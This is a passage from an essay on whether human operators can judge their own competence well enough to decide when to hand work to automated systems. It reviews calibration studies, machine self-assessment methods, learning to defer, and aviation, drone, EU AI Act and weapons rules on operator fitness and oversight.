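On average, participants rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 and classified 81 percent of contacts correctly. If the ratings are read as percentages, participants were slightly underconfident. After each scenario, they answered true-or-false questions about what had been going on and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 57 to 67 percent of these right, when guessing would give about 50, and were overconfident by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points.

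The same people slightly underestimated how well they classified contacts and overestimated their situation awareness. One possible reason, as with monitoring a drone, is that people don't know about the changes they missed. If so, an operator's confidence that they understand the situation is poor evidence that they do.

Participants' confidence also hardly changed between scenarios, even though their accuracy ranged from 77 to 85 percent. In the hardest scenario, they identified only 60 percent of the suspect contacts, but 96 percent of the contacts they called suspect really were. An operator who remembers that nearly all of their alarms were justified could easily think they did well, despite missing four in ten suspect contacts.

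Schulze and colleagues compare group averages, so their results don't show whether the more confident participants were also the more accurate ones. With 35 people, a study could detect only a fairly strong relationship anyway.

### How much operators can learn about themselves

How much operators can learn about their own competence depends largely on how often they do the task alone and see a clear result. The pilot whose skill has dropped from 90 percent to 70 could discover this in one session. She would expect to succeed in 18 of 20 attempts by hand, but she now has only about a 4 percent chance of doing that well. To establish that she is now worse than the machine, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, she would need about 84 attempts before the margin of error was as small as the ten-point gap.

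She also has to give the results enough weight. Suppose she holds her old opinion as firmly as if it rested on nine successes in ten attempts, and she then succeeds 14 times in 20. She should lower her estimate to about 77 percent and hand the work to the machine. If she revises it as slowly as people revised their beliefs about an AI in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, she will stop at 83 percent and keep flying.

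Takeovers are much harder to learn about. An operator who wants to know how often they take over successfully, to within ten percentage points, also needs about 84 cases. If the machine fails once a month, that will take seven years, and their skill will have changed by then. A simulator can produce failures faster, but the operator will be expecting them.

In difficult cases, operators face the same problem as Ruth, who knew her average but not which manoeuvres to keep. To get near 90 percent, Fügener and colleagues' participants would have had to know which of the hard photographs they could classify, and their certainty ratings barely predicted which ones those were.

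Premise 5 is therefore plausible for manual tasks that operators practise often and alone, and for gaps between operator and machine that are large enough to notice. It is doubtful for close decisions about hard cases, and probably false for monitoring and takeovers, at least if operators can rely only on everyday experience.

In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people without AI overestimated themselves by nearly four problems in 20, or about 20 percentage points, even with a bonus for accuracy. In the earlier model of delegation, with a spread of ten points, an operator who overrates themselves by 20 points and is ten points worse than the machine keeps the task 84 percent of the time. The figure would be lower for people who only partly follow their self-assessment, but a safety rule that relies on operators to correct a 20-point error by reflecting on their own ability is unlikely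 to work. Operators would need someone to measure their performance without the machine, or an arrangement in which the decision to delegate doesn't depend on their self-assessment.

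## Training, displays and allocation by the machine

If operators misjudge their own competence, designers can try to correct this through training and feedback. They can also make delegation depend less on the operator's judgement by building machines that estimate their own competence, assign the work themselves or refuse dangerous commands.

### Three ways to calibrate confidence

Ma and colleagues ran three experiments on whether correcting people's self-confidence helps them use an AI's advice. Participants read short profiles of real people, with details such as age and occupation, and guessed whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence in each guess from 50 to 100 percent. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles, and its confidence was well calibrated. It averaged 60 percent confidence on ten profiles and got six right, and it averaged 90 percent on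 the other ten and got nine right.

In the first experiment, 94 people made a guess, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. Those with larger calibration errors gave more wrong final answers, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Differences in skill could explain both correlations, because people who guess badly tend to be overconfident and also give more wrong answers whatever the AI advises. Showing participants the AI's confidence improved neither their accuracy nor their calibration.

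The second experiment removed the AI and tested three ways of calibrating self-confidence on 241 people. Everyone judged ten profiles as usual and then 20 more, either with one of these methods or, in the control group, without any:

- **Think the opposite:** before rating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
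- **Thinking in bets:** participants could bet up to ten coins on each guess, from an account of 200 coins worth $1.
- **Feedback:** before the main task, participants judged 20 extra profiles. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy, compared with the control group | Calibration error, compared with the control group | Main cost |
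|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Higher | Lower | More mental effort and a more complicated process |
| Thinking in bets | Higher | No significant difference | Needs something to bet with |
| Feedback | Higher | Lower | An extra session, and cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because losing coins didn't matter enough to people. Ten coins were worth five cents. The rules of the bet may also be to blame. If someone has a chance p of being right and bets b coins, their expected gain is:

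**(2p − 1) × b**

This is positive whenever p is above 50 percent, so a person who wants as many coins as possible should bet all ten whether they are 55 or 95 percent sure, and has no reason to work out which.

The control group was the worst calibrated, but it rated its own self-confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs. An employer therefore can't identify who needs this training by asking operators whether their self-confidence is appropriate.

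Part of the benefit of feedback may be practice, since the feedback group saw 20 more right answers than anyone else. If practice raises a person's accuracy from 70 to 76 percent while their confidence stays at 78, their calibration error falls from eight points to two. Practice can't explain why thinking the opposite worked, because the group that used that technique saw no extra answers.

In the third experiment, 117 people used the AI's advice and could see its confidence. Of these, 57 had the feedback session first. They were better calibrated than the rest, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was theirs or the AI's. They were also more accurate, but much of that advantage existed before they saw any advice. Their first guesses were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI, and the advice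 did not significantly improve their accuracy.

When the AI was right, participants who had the feedback session gave fewer wrong final answers than those who had not, but the difference was not significant when the AI was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often people ended up right after initially disagreeing with the AI, which is the fairest test of reliance because it depends less on how good their first guesses were. Feedback increased errors on the seven of 20 profiles where the AI's confidence was misleading. The AI was confidently wrong on one of these and right with low confidence on the other six, and going with the more confident party in such cases tends to give the wrong answer.

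The feedback session improved people's income judgments and calibration, but it did not clearly improve their decisions about whom to believe. The tutorial that He and colleagues tested on logic questions also had no significant effect on reliance overall.

### Displays of performance and prompts to plan

Operators who compare themselves with a machine could use feedback on their own performance or on the machine's. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) compared how useful each kind is for noticing changes in a system's reliability, with two groups of ten people. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects trust and self-confidence when the automation's reliability varies. Such changes are hard for any display of past results to show, because an average over the last 100 flights may not reflect how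 the machine performs now.

Showing people more results does not necessarily help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs. A display of past performance slightly worsened how well people matched their reliance to the AI's correctness, though the change was not statistically significant. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A record of averages would leave an operator, like Ruth, knowing whether they or the machine performs better overall but not which manoeuvres to keep.

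Li and colleagues found a drift in self-confidence, so a display of the machine's confidence should appear only after operators have given their own estimate, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

A less direct approach is to make people plan their work before they hand it over. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) with 297 people, who each wrote two professional briefs with an AI model. For the first brief, about half used an interface with extra panels. One panel had questions about the message, the reader and the desired outcome, and another helped them break the task into parts and choose which considerations to address. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

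| Measure | With panels | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Workload during the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for the second brief, from 0 to 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |

The panels raised the quality of the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and people who had used them still scored 0.07 points higher on the second. Another AI model scored the briefs. Human raters of a sample of 107 briefs found larger differences, of about 0.44 and 0.43 points, but they saw the briefs with headings and other formatting, which may have influenced them. The result for recall is less certain because only about half the participants returned for the test, and Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study.

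The trial is evidence that planning improves the instructions people give a machine, but it did not measure whether people's confidence matched their performance. A similar panel might still help a bridge inspector. It could prompt the inspector to specify which joints need a close look, who will fly at each one, and at what wind speed the inspection should stop. The inspector would then make some delegation decisions before the battery warning comes on.

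People who used the panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. Asking people to think the opposite was similarly effective and unpleasant in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Employers who choose training based on how much operators like it might therefore reject the methods that work.

### Flagging an overconfident trainee

Instructors could give this kind of training only to the people who need it if they could identify them early. Hidden Markov models, which researchers have used to describe how drone trainees fly, might help them do this. An instructor would collect flights from trainees who had rated their skill beforehand and then taken a separate flying test. Software would fit one model to the flights of overconfident trainees and another to everyone else's. When a new trainee flew, the software would calculate how probable their control inputs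 were under each model and flag the trainee if the first model fitted much better.

Suppose that one in five trainees is overconfident, and that a new trainee's inputs are six times as probable under the model of an overconfident trainee as under the alternative. The odds that the trainee is overconfident rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60 percent. An instructor who acted on evidence of this strength would be wrong about two trainees in five. That error rate may be acceptable for assigning an extra lesson, but not for failing someone.

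No one appears to have published a test of such a flag. The existing studies compare groups of trainees, which is easier than identifying one person in time to help them. A proper test would apply the flag to new trainees, check it against ratings they gave before flying, and then give a lesson to a random half of those flagged to see whether it reduced crashes.

An instructor could more simply ask trainees to predict their score before each practice flight and record the prediction errors. This measures overconfidence directly instead of inferring it from joystick inputs. A model of those inputs would be worth the extra effort only if it found overconfident trainees sooner, or found ones who had learned to give modest predictions.

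### How a machine estimates its own competence

A machine's assessment of its own abilities can also be poor. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe a method for calculating what a machine can do, called factorized machine self-confidence. The machine's software compares the likely outcomes of a task with a standard that a person has set, so "self-confidence" here doesn't mean a feeling of certainty.

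The method divides this estimate into five factors:

- **Task interpretation:** whether the software has turned the user's instructions into the right goal.
- **Model quality:** how well its model of the world matches what its sensors report.
- **Solver quality:** how close its planning method comes to the best or most trusted one.
- **Expected outcome:** how likely its plan is to produce a result the user would accept.
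- **Past experience:** how its results on similar tasks compared with what it had predicted.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) write in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that researchers had until then fully implemented and validated only the measures of expected outcome and solver quality.

A navigation task shows how the expected outcome works. In Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, a simulated robot has to cross a grid to a goal. Falling into a crater ends the task, and driving over debris can knock the robot onto a neighbouring square at random. The robot's software does the following before it sets off:

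1. It works out the best move from every square, counting −1 for each move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a crater.
2. It simulates the journey 100 times and adds up the score for each run.
3. It compares each score with the lowest one the user would accept, which was zero in this experiment.
4. It calculates U, the scores above zero weighted by how often they occurred, and L, the same for the amounts by which scores fell below zero.
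5. It converts the ratio of U to L into a number from −1 to 1, and displays one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good".

The formula printed for the last step can never give a negative number, so it seems to leave out a logarithm. With the logarithm included, it simplifies to:

**expected outcome = (U − L) / (U + L)**

Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 20 moves in 80 of 100 runs, scoring 80 each time, and falls into a crater after ten moves in the other 20 runs, scoring −110 each time. Then U is 0.8 × 80 = 64 and L is 0.2 × 110 = 22. The result is (64 − 22) / (64 + 22), or 0.49, which is rated "good". If 40 runs ended in a crater instead, the result would be 0.04, or "fair".

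The label is hard to compare with an operator's own success rate. In this example, "good" covers success rates from about 70 to 91 percent, so an operator who succeeds 80 percent of the time would need the percentage behind the label to know whether they or the robot is better.

An estimate made before the task can also go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's method therefore compares each new observation with the robot's predictions, using a "surprise index", which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose a drone's model gives a 70 percent chance that it will be on its route, 20 percent that it will be one metre off, 8 percent two metres off and 2 percent three metres off. If the drone is two metres off, the index is 2 percent. If the designer has set a threshold of 5 percent, the index is below it, so the drone repeats its simulations and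 updates its estimate. The researchers tested the method on simulated and real robots, but involved a person only in a small demonstration.

These estimates are only as good as the designer's assumptions. If a bridge drone's model leaves out the turbulence under the deck, the drone can simulate 100 safe flights and then hit the bridge. The surprise index could reveal the mistake, but only once the drone is in the turbulence.

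### What operators did with the estimates

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested the labels on 155 people recruited online. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort the mission. Each task was worth five points. Participants lost all five if the robot hit a crater, three if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Some tasks had no label. For the others, some participants saw labels the robot calculated, and others saw labels chosen at random.

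People failed significantly less often with calculated labels than with none. They also aborted more, so some of the avoided failures were probably missions they gave up on. Their trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly. When the label was "bad" or "very bad", they did more of the driving. They tended to do this whether or not the label was accurate, so a machine that misjudges its own competence could lead an operator to make worse choices than they would with no label.

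The experiment provides little evidence about people who misjudge their own competence. Driving by hand meant pressing four arrow buttons, and debris didn't knock the robot off course in manual control, so anyone who paid attention could probably do it. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which similar reports helped supervisors assign delivery tasks that simulated vehicles could do and reject those they couldn't. If those supervisors were choosing whether to send the vehicle or keep it back, as in Israelsen and colleagues' example, their own driving ability didn't matter either.

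*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. Sixteen people each worked with two image classifiers, which sorted 50 photographs at a time into categories such as cats, trucks and ships. Both classifiers were right 80 percent of the time. One measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen label, which is a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was right. For each photograph, the screen showed whether the classifier needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the photograph themselves.

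These are the average results for the first eight people:

| Measure, out of 50 photographs | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Person left a wrong answer alone | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34 percent higher with trained self-assessment in this round, and about 52 percent higher in a second round with eight different people. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with AI experience at the laboratory that ran the study, so other people might react differently.

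This worked so well because people were almost always right when they labelled a photograph themselves. In the table, an accuracy of 95 percent means 2.5 mistakes in 50 photographs, and 2.4 of those were classifier errors that nobody corrected. The researchers had chosen clear pictures of familiar things, so the right policy was to take over whenever the classifier was likely to be wrong. Warmsley and colleagues leave for future work tasks in which people may be unsure of their own ability.

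### Systems that assign the work

Warmsley and colleagues' system also adjusted how often it asked for help. In the first round, it asked whenever its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50 percent. The threshold fell by five points when a person ignored a request and rose by five when they stepped in unasked.

A competence-aware system learns from people's responses when to act alone and when to ask, separately for each kind of situation. Suppose a drone inspecting a bridge proposes where to take close-up photographs, and the inspector has approved 49 of its 50 proposals in still air but only 12 of 20 in gusts. If a bad move is 20 times as bad as interrupting her, the drone should ask whenever the chance of a bad move is above 5 percent. It therefore acts alone in still air, where the chance is about 2 percent, and asks in gusts, where it is 40 percent.

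This works only if the inspector's responses are correct, because the system can build her misjudgment of her own skill into how it divides the work. If she overrates her own flying, she may reject good proposals in gusts and take the joysticks. The system then underrates the drone's flying in gusts and gives her more of that work, even though the drone does it better.

Learning to defer avoids this by training on results instead of approvals. Designers collect cases with known answers, along with the answers that people gave. They then train a model that both answers cases and decides who should answer each one. It should give a case to the person when:

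**chance the person is right − cost of the person's time > chance the machine is right**

Here is a made-up example with 100 photographs of each kind, ignoring the cost of the inspector's time:

| Photographs | Program right | Inspector right |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 90 | 80 |
| Hairline cracks | 60 | 85 |
| Joints in deep shadow | 70 | 65 |

Alone, the program gets 220 of the 300 photographs right. If it hands over every kind of photograph on which it is right less than 75 percent of the time, the total rises to 240, but this includes the shadowed joints, on which the inspector is less accurate than the program. A program that has learned to defer keeps the shadowed joints, and the total rises to 245.

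Suppose the company gives the same program to a second inspector, who judges only 50 of the hairline cracks correctly. The program still hands over the hairline cracks, and the total falls to 210, ten fewer than the program would get alone.

Hard limits need less information about the operator. A geofence is a software boundary that a drone will not cross, whatever the operator commands. If it keeps the drone two metres from the steel, an inspector who overrates her flying may take blurred photographs but shouldn't hit a column. The designer still has to choose the distance. A wide margin protects weak pilots but stops a skilled one from getting close enough to photograph a hairline crack. A geofence that relies on satellite positioning would also stop working under the deck, where the drone loses the signal and the inspector has to fly by hand.

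### Half of the comparison

If machines can estimate their own competence, assign the work and block the worst mistakes, operators may not need to know how competent they themselves are. This is a serious objection to the argument that safe delegation requires accurate self-assessment. The objection is strongest for hard limits, which prevent some accidents without anyone judging the operator's competence.

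A machine that only reports its own competence helps less, because operators may still misjudge theirs. Suppose a drone correctly reports that it will succeed 70 percent of the time at a joint. An inspector who would succeed 60 percent of the time but believes it is 80 will still take manual control. In the earlier model of delegation, a perfect report from the machine would reduce the largest expected loss only from 2.4 points to 1.7.

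When the system assigns the work and the operator can't overrule it, the allocation depends on the system's estimate of the operator's competence, not the operator's own. That estimate can be wrong in the same ways. If a program rates an inspector 15 points too high, it will give her the same photographs she would have kept if she had made that mistake herself.

A crude estimate of human accuracy can be enough when people and machines have different strengths. In Fügener and colleagues' simulation, the AI delegated well using only people's average accuracy. Participants did not have to know their own accuracy, but the researchers still had to measure the average.

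### Records instead of introspection

Designers can reply that they already propose to measure people. An employer can record how often each inspector gets a sharp photograph in gusts with the drone's corrections turned off, and let the system use that figure. A licensing test is a small record of this kind. The employer's record can cover more flights than anyone could remember, and it doesn't depend on the inspector's mood or vanity.

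This reply works well for frequent tasks with a clear result. Even a short record is useful if the system combines it with other people's. Suppose inspectors at a company succeed on 70 percent of attempts in gusts, and the system gives that average the weight of 20 attempts. If a new inspector succeeds on nine of her first ten, the system estimates her success rate at (14 + 9) / 30, or 77 percent. As she flies more, her own results count for more.

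Monitoring is harder to measure because failures are rare, but employers can create harmless ones. They could mix photographs of known cracks into those a program has marked as sound, and count how many of the cracks an inspector notices. Measuring her detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 84 such tests, or 21 working days at four a day. Takeovers are even harder to measure, because deliberately making a drone drift towards a column is dangerous, and an operator in a simulator expects trouble.

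Operators also have to accept the record of their performance or lose the power to overrule it. Ma and colleagues discuss an earlier system that estimated how likely a person was to be right on each case and adapted the interface to match. It was less effective because some users doubted its estimate of them. Fügener and colleagues' participants improved significantly only when software enforced the rule for delegating. But enforcement also prevents operators from correcting the system when it is wrong.

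An inspector may be the only one who knows that she slept for just three hours last night, so replacing introspection entirely with a record of past performance would throw away useful information. One compromise is to let operators turn down work that their record shows they can do, but not claim work that it shows they can't. If the record puts her at 85 percent and the drone at 80, but she feels ill and thinks she would manage only 70, she can leave the joint to the drone. If the record puts her at 70 percent, the drone still inspects the joint, even if she feels sure of 95.

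This rule blocks overconfident choices, but it also blocks some good ones, because the operator may really be unusually sharp that day. Operators who underrate themselves could still hand over work they do better than the machine. The rule also helps only if operators aren't penalized for turning down work. Otherwise they may keep their doubts to themselves, as the trainee on Flight 214 did.

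## What laws and licensing rules ask of the operator

US aviation law already resembles this compromise. Pilots must turn down a flight their licence allows if they feel ill, but feeling unusually sharp doesn't entitle them to fly unlicensed or beyond the limit on working hours.

Rules on health and fatigue come closest to requiring self-knowledge from operators. None of the main rules in US aviation, the EU's AI Act, US policy on autonomous weapons or German law on automated cars requires operators to compare their own skill with the machine's before deciding which of them should do a task.

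### Fitness, skill and testing

Whether someone should fly depends on three questions, and US aviation rules leave them to different people:

| Question | Who answers it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Am I well and rested? | Mostly the pilot | By declining to fly when unfit, within limits on working hours and, for many pilots, after a medical examination |
| Can I do this manoeuvre today? | The pilot | By judgement, subject to a general ban on careless or reckless flying |
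| Has this person shown enough skill or knowledge? | An examiner, instructor or employer | By tests, licences and records of recent practice |

The health rules for pilots are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Section 61.53 bars people with a medical certificate from serving as a required pilot while they know, or have "reason to know", of a condition that would disqualify them. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners*, the ban also covers some medication and treatment.

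Section 107.17 applies a similar test to small drones. Under the text in CustomsMobile's *§ 107.17*, the remote pilot, anyone else at the controls, and the observers who help to watch the drone may not take part if they know or have reason to know that they have a physical or mental condition that would interfere with safe operation. These rules don't require drone pilots to hold a medical certificate, so the pilots' own judgement is the main check on their health.

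Under the "reason to know" standard, pilots can't excuse themselves just by failing to notice a problem. Suppose a pilot slept for three hours and feels fine. She doesn't know that she is impaired, but she knows how long she slept, which arguably gives her reason to know. A pilot with a hidden heart condition and no symptoms has no such evidence, and doesn't break the rule by flying. The standard therefore requires less than accurate self-knowledge, since pilots can be wrong about their fitness as long as they haven't ignored evidence they had.

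This is a sensible way to write a rule for people who judge themselves inaccurately, because they can count their hours of sleep or read the warning on a packet of pills more reliably than they can judge how alert they are. Pilots' training uses the same approach. The IMSAFE checklist, which *Flight Fitness* reproduces, covers illness, medication, stress, alcohol and fatigue before a flight, but not whether the pilot can land in that day's crosswind.

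The US rule *Part 68—Requirements for Operating Certain Small Aircraft Without a Medical Certificate* lets some pilots fly without a regular medical certificate if they take a course that covers how to assess their own health, but not their flying. They also sign a checklist to affirm that they understand the ban on flying with a medical condition they know or have reason to know about.

### How the FAA came to rely on tired pilots

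Airline pilots have further duties under section 117.5. They must report for work rested, must state before each flight that they are fit for duty, and may not accept a flight if they are too tired to fly it safely. The FAA had first proposed a stricter rule.

In 2010 the agency proposed that airlines should also assess whether pilots were fit when they arrived, and ground any who showed signs of fatigue. Pilots would have had to report colleagues who seemed too tired. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the proposal cited research showing that people typically underestimate how tired they are.

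The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which explains the final rule, reports that airlines objected to a proposed duty to assess pilots for fatigue because they had no objective scientific standard for measuring it. The FAA agreed and dropped the duty. It still encouraged airlines to assess pilots voluntarily, because fatigue has visible signs, even though nobody had turned them into a general standard.

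That left the pilots' own judgement, which other commenters distrusted. NJASAP, a pilots' union, cited NASA research showing that fatigue impairs judgement and may leave people unable to tell how alert they are. Boeing wanted the rule to include more objective factors, such as the time of day and how much a pilot had slept in the past 24 hours. It also worried that pilots would misjudge at the start of a shift whether they could safely finish it.

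The FAA replied that pilots would receive training about fatigue, and that anyone who became too tired during a shift could stop. Letting pilots stop helps with Boeing's worry about prediction, but not with pilots who can't tell that they are too tired. Training may teach them the signs of fatigue, but they would still have to notice those signs while impaired, and the FAA had itself cited evidence that people misjudge their own fatigue.

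Dropping the airlines' checks probably made flying somewhat less safe. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pilots arrive too tired to fly. A supervisor who recognises half of them, and wrongly stops 5 percent of the rested ones, would ground 25 tired pilots and about 48 rested ones. Airlines would understandably dislike grounding so many rested pilots, but without the checks, some of the 25 tired ones will fly unless they would all have reported themselves.

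Fixed limits protect pilots who can't tell that they are tired. Under the FAA's 2012 rule, airlines had to give pilots ten hours off before a shift, including a chance to sleep for eight. An ordinary crew could spend no more than eight or nine hours at the controls, depending on when the shift began, and shifts had to be shorter at night. The FAA wrote that no single element of the rule was enough, so it didn't rely only on pilots' own judgment of their fatigue.

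Whom these limits cover also depends on cost. The FAA left out cargo airlines, although it considered the causes of fatigue universal. Tired cargo pilots are presumably no better at judging their own competence than tired passenger pilots, but the FAA estimated that including cargo airlines would cost $306 million, while avoiding one fatal cargo accident would be worth $20 million to $33 million.

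### Who tests skill

Airlines depend much less on pilots' own judgment when it comes to skill. *§ 121.383 Airman*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars an airline from using anyone as a pilot without a current FAA certificate. Private pilots need a review with an instructor every two years. To carry passengers, they must also have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days while handling the controls themselves.

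The three landings required by the 90-day rule show that a pilot has practiced, but they are weak evidence of skill. The rule sets no standard for how good the landings must be, and a pilot who botches one in ten has about a 73 percent chance of making three good ones in a row. Still, the rule helps keep an expert's opinion of her own flying up to date, because she has to fly by hand occasionally and sees how well she does.

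The US rules for small drones require much less testing. An applicant has to demonstrate aeronautical knowledge, as Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.61 Eligibility* shows. Most people do this with a written test and must then refresh their knowledge every two years. There is no flying test, so a bridge inspector can hold a valid certificate without ever having shown an examiner that she can keep a drone steady in a gust.

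In the European Union, pilots who want to fly certain small drones fairly close to people must pass theory exams, practise on their own and then declare that they have completed the practice. They don't have to declare that they fly well, but this is still a rare case of a regulator taking a pilot's word on something close to skill.

Regulators usually test operators' skill but accept their own declarations of fitness, because skill changes more slowly. A pilot who can land an aircraft on Monday can almost certainly still do it on Friday, and a test remains informative for months. A medical examination in March can't show whether the pilot slept the night before a flight in April. To check fitness in person, an examiner would have to meet every crew before every flight, and would still have no agreed measure of fatigue. Pilots also have information about their own condition that nobody else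 has.

Believing a pilot who admits to being unfit is also less dangerous than believing one who claims to be skilled. If the admission is wrong, the flight leaves late or with someone else, whereas people may die if an unskilled pilot is believed. But a statement that one *is* fit carries the same danger as a claim to skill, and section 117.5 requires that statement before every flight. Regulators accept it because they have no good alternative, not because pilots are known to judge their own fitness reliably.

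### A competent pilot at the wrong joint

Licensing and medical rules don't address the most important decision in delegation, which is whether to take manual control of a particular task or leave it to the machine. For example, an inspector who is healthy, rested and certified might pause her drone's route at a joint, take over the joysticks in a gusty wind, and hit the steel. She misjudged her ability to fly by hand at that joint on that day, and she couldn't have learned this from any licence or medical rule.

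The drone rules apply a "reason to know" test to the pilot's health and to the drone, but not to the pilot's skill. According to eCFR's *§ 107.15 Condition for safe operation*, a pilot must check the drone before each flight and may not continue once they know or have reason to know that it is no longer safe to fly. No equivalent rule requires them to stop when they have reason to know that a manoeuvre is beyond their ability. The nearest rule is a general ban on flying carelessly or recklessly in a way that endangers other people or their property.

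An investigator who applied that ban after a crash would have to decide whether her choice was careless, not just wrong. It probably was careless if she had tried the manoeuvre in gusts 20 times and failed eight times, but it may have been an ordinary mistake if she had a good record and misread the wind. Either way, she couldn't have used the ban beforehand to decide who should fly.

Even a perfect flying test wouldn't show whether the operator or the drone should do the work, because a test sets a minimum and delegation requires comparing the two. Suppose a regulator required inspectors to succeed on 80 percent of attempts. An inspector who succeeds on 85 percent could legally take over from a drone that succeeds on 95 percent, while one who succeeds on 75 percent would have to leave the work to a drone that succeeds on only 60 percent.

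The FAA advises pilots to set "personal minimums", such as the strongest crosswind in which they will land. This lets them judge their skill calmly before the flight, but they still have to know which limits to choose.

### Moving responsibility to the company

The FAA wants to rely less on the individual pilot when drones fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. It has proposed a rule for routine flights of this kind, Part 108, which CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes as a separate route alongside the existing Part 107. An inspector who watches her drone from beside a bridge could stay under Part 107, while a company that inspects 50 bridges from an office would probably come under Part 108.

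The proposal's "operator" is the company rather than the person at the screen. Employees wouldn't need pilot certificates, according to NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots. Instead, the company would appoint a supervisor responsible for overall safety and a "flight coordinator" to oversee individual aircraft. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that the supervisor would be responsible for making sure staff were adequately trained.

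It is less clear how often a person would watch a given flight. NAAA says every company must have a coordinator. SkyTrade, a vendor rather than a regulator, says in its guide that a flight would need one only if the manufacturer's instructions required it. If SkyTrade is right, the manufacturer could in effect decide whether a human supervises at all, and it would often be wrong to assume that the operator decides who does what.

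DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) reports that companies would have to train their staff, keep detailed records, and make sure that people are qualified and fit for duty. This moves back towards what the FAA gave up for airlines in 2012. Companies could include measurements of skill in those records, but they would also need some way to tell whether staff are too fatigued to work, which is the problem airlines complained about.

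Whether any of this becomes law depends on the final rule, which the FAA sent for White House review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) wrote in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance wasn't yet public. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline.

### AI systems, weapons and cars

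The European Union's AI Act also gives most of the duties to organisations. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply yet. Article 14 will require suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a limited kind of self-knowledge, because an overseer can know that people in general defer too much to automation without knowing whether she does, or in which cases. Students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study correctly judged that their automated adviser was less accurate than they were, but using it still lowered their accuracy. Article 14 also places the duty on the supplier, who has to make awareness possible, so an overseer who remains unaware hasn't broken it.

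Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't specify a test of competence, so an employer could rely on a course certificate, a work record or the employee's own assurance. Of these, only the work record would reveal much about how well that person catches the system's mistakes.

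The 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act required companies to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough AI literacy. The Act defined this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks, a definition that mostly concerns the machine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Neither version covers workers' assessment of their own competence.

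US weapons policy has a similar emphasis. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Training must help them understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, and anyone who uses it must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The directive relies on training and design to secure sound human judgment, and doesn't require operators to show that they know when their own judgment is poor.

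German road law comes closer to requiring self-knowledge than any of these. Since 2017, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a highly automated system drives. But they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when obvious circumstances show that it is no longer working within its intended conditions.

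To obey the law, a driver has to know how much attention she can withdraw and still take over in time. If the car gives her ten seconds, she may read a newspaper only if she can put it down and understand the traffic within that time. Most drivers have never timed themselves, and takeovers are too rare to teach them how long they need. So the law relies on drivers to assess their own ability in an area where people are probably worst at judging it.

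### Whether these duties shift the blame

Critics argue that such duties let companies blame the operator for failures they built into the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest, because the nearest person takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the algorithms.

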